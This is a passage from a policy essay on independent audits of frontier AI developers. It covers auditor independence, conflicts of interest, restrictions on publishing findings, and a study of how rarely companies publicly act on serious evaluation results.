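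| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies will thus hire their auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards in place. An auditor can begin by studying the company, but she cannot check its controls against the standards until they exist. She also has no deadline for finishing.

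The public knows which companies will hire auditors and by when. The announcements do not appear to cover which firms the companies will choose, whether the auditors will see weights, logs or only documents, whether they can interview staff, or what they may publish. It is also unclear what would happen if a company refused an auditor's request. A company could presumably keep its promise, and announce that it had hired an external auditor, whether it let the auditor examine every model or paid only for a few weeks of interviews and document reviews, which is less than the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose.

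Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly argues that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore, she writes, fulfil the same commitment with very different rigour. She gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Customers may mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system, and the firm may even have helped design the controls it assessed. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and an independent review of the auditors' own work.

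Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring her firm business and keep out some competitors. Another working auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), openly acknowledges the same motive and argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Their financial interest is a good reason to look closely at the remedy, especially accreditation, which can exclude small research groups that know more about AI models than about accounting. Anyone can check the criticism against the text of the Accord, so the auditors' interest does not weaken it. Desai also warns that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers, and says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every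 part of an AI system.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Under most of these arrangements, the developer pays the auditor. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. The first rule clearly covers an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it covers a firm that also earns millions from the developer for consulting, as Arthur Andersen did from Enron.

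Neither rule covers the choice of auditor. Suppose a developer asks three honest firms for their views on a doubtful point, and each has a 50% chance of agreeing with it. If the firms decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 87.5%, and the developer can hire that one. The developer has then selected a favourable result without paying for it, just as a company can by running a test several times and publishing the best score. A regulator could prevent this by appointing the auditor itself, as the European Commission can when it brings in experts to evaluate a model. Rules that make it hard to replace an auditor after an unfavourable report would also help.

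The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. These belong together because an evaluator needs access to find problems and the right to publish to warn others about them. AEF-1 covers the conditions for an evaluation, so a weak test could still meet it, and it binds only those who adopt it. The companies could adopt it for their new auditors under the Accord, which would answer some of Desai's questions without a new law.

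An evaluator's right to publish often depends on when it gets access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records OpenAI's terms as of November 2025. Evaluators could publish without approval if they independently tested a model that was already public. If they tested it before release under a confidentiality agreement, they needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI could redact the publication. These terms restrict evaluators most before release, when a warning would be most useful because the company can still delay the model.

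Some contracts go further and let the developer stop publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, discusses such "exit clauses". These clauses may persuade a hesitant company to take part, but if it dislikes the findings, the public may learn only that a review took place. As with unreported test runs, readers cannot tell how many reviews went unpublished unless companies announce each one before it begins.

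Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to better terms for METR's Frontier Risk Report. They all gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. METR still removed some supporting context and did not mark each omission.

Different parties can receive different amounts of detail from an assessment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings to the assessed company and a public oversight body, and giving a business that uses the model the findings about its own use. The shop assistant's builder could then learn how the rented model behaves with its tools and prompts without seeing the developer's secrets. The public would learn less, but the oversight body could tell if a company had hidden a bad result.

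### Whether companies act on the findings

An audit protects customers only if somebody acts on its findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of such action in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluations of leading models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

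They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the team had set beforehand. For each one, they searched for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

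They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. In the other 25, a reader can see that a company was told about a serious problem and responded suitably. Governments did not do much better. The team found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on. A company may fix a weakness quietly, perhaps to avoid drawing attackers to it, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the people who showed it was needed, and both would count as no response. The true response rate is therefore probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently and in a way that others can attribute and verify.

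A comparison of organisations that evaluate AI with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The proposal for independent verification organisations includes one version of these procedures. After an adverse finding, the company would document what it did and why, and send this record to both the verifier and the oversight body. The verifier would then retest the system in the setting where people use it and check that the fix had not broken anything else.
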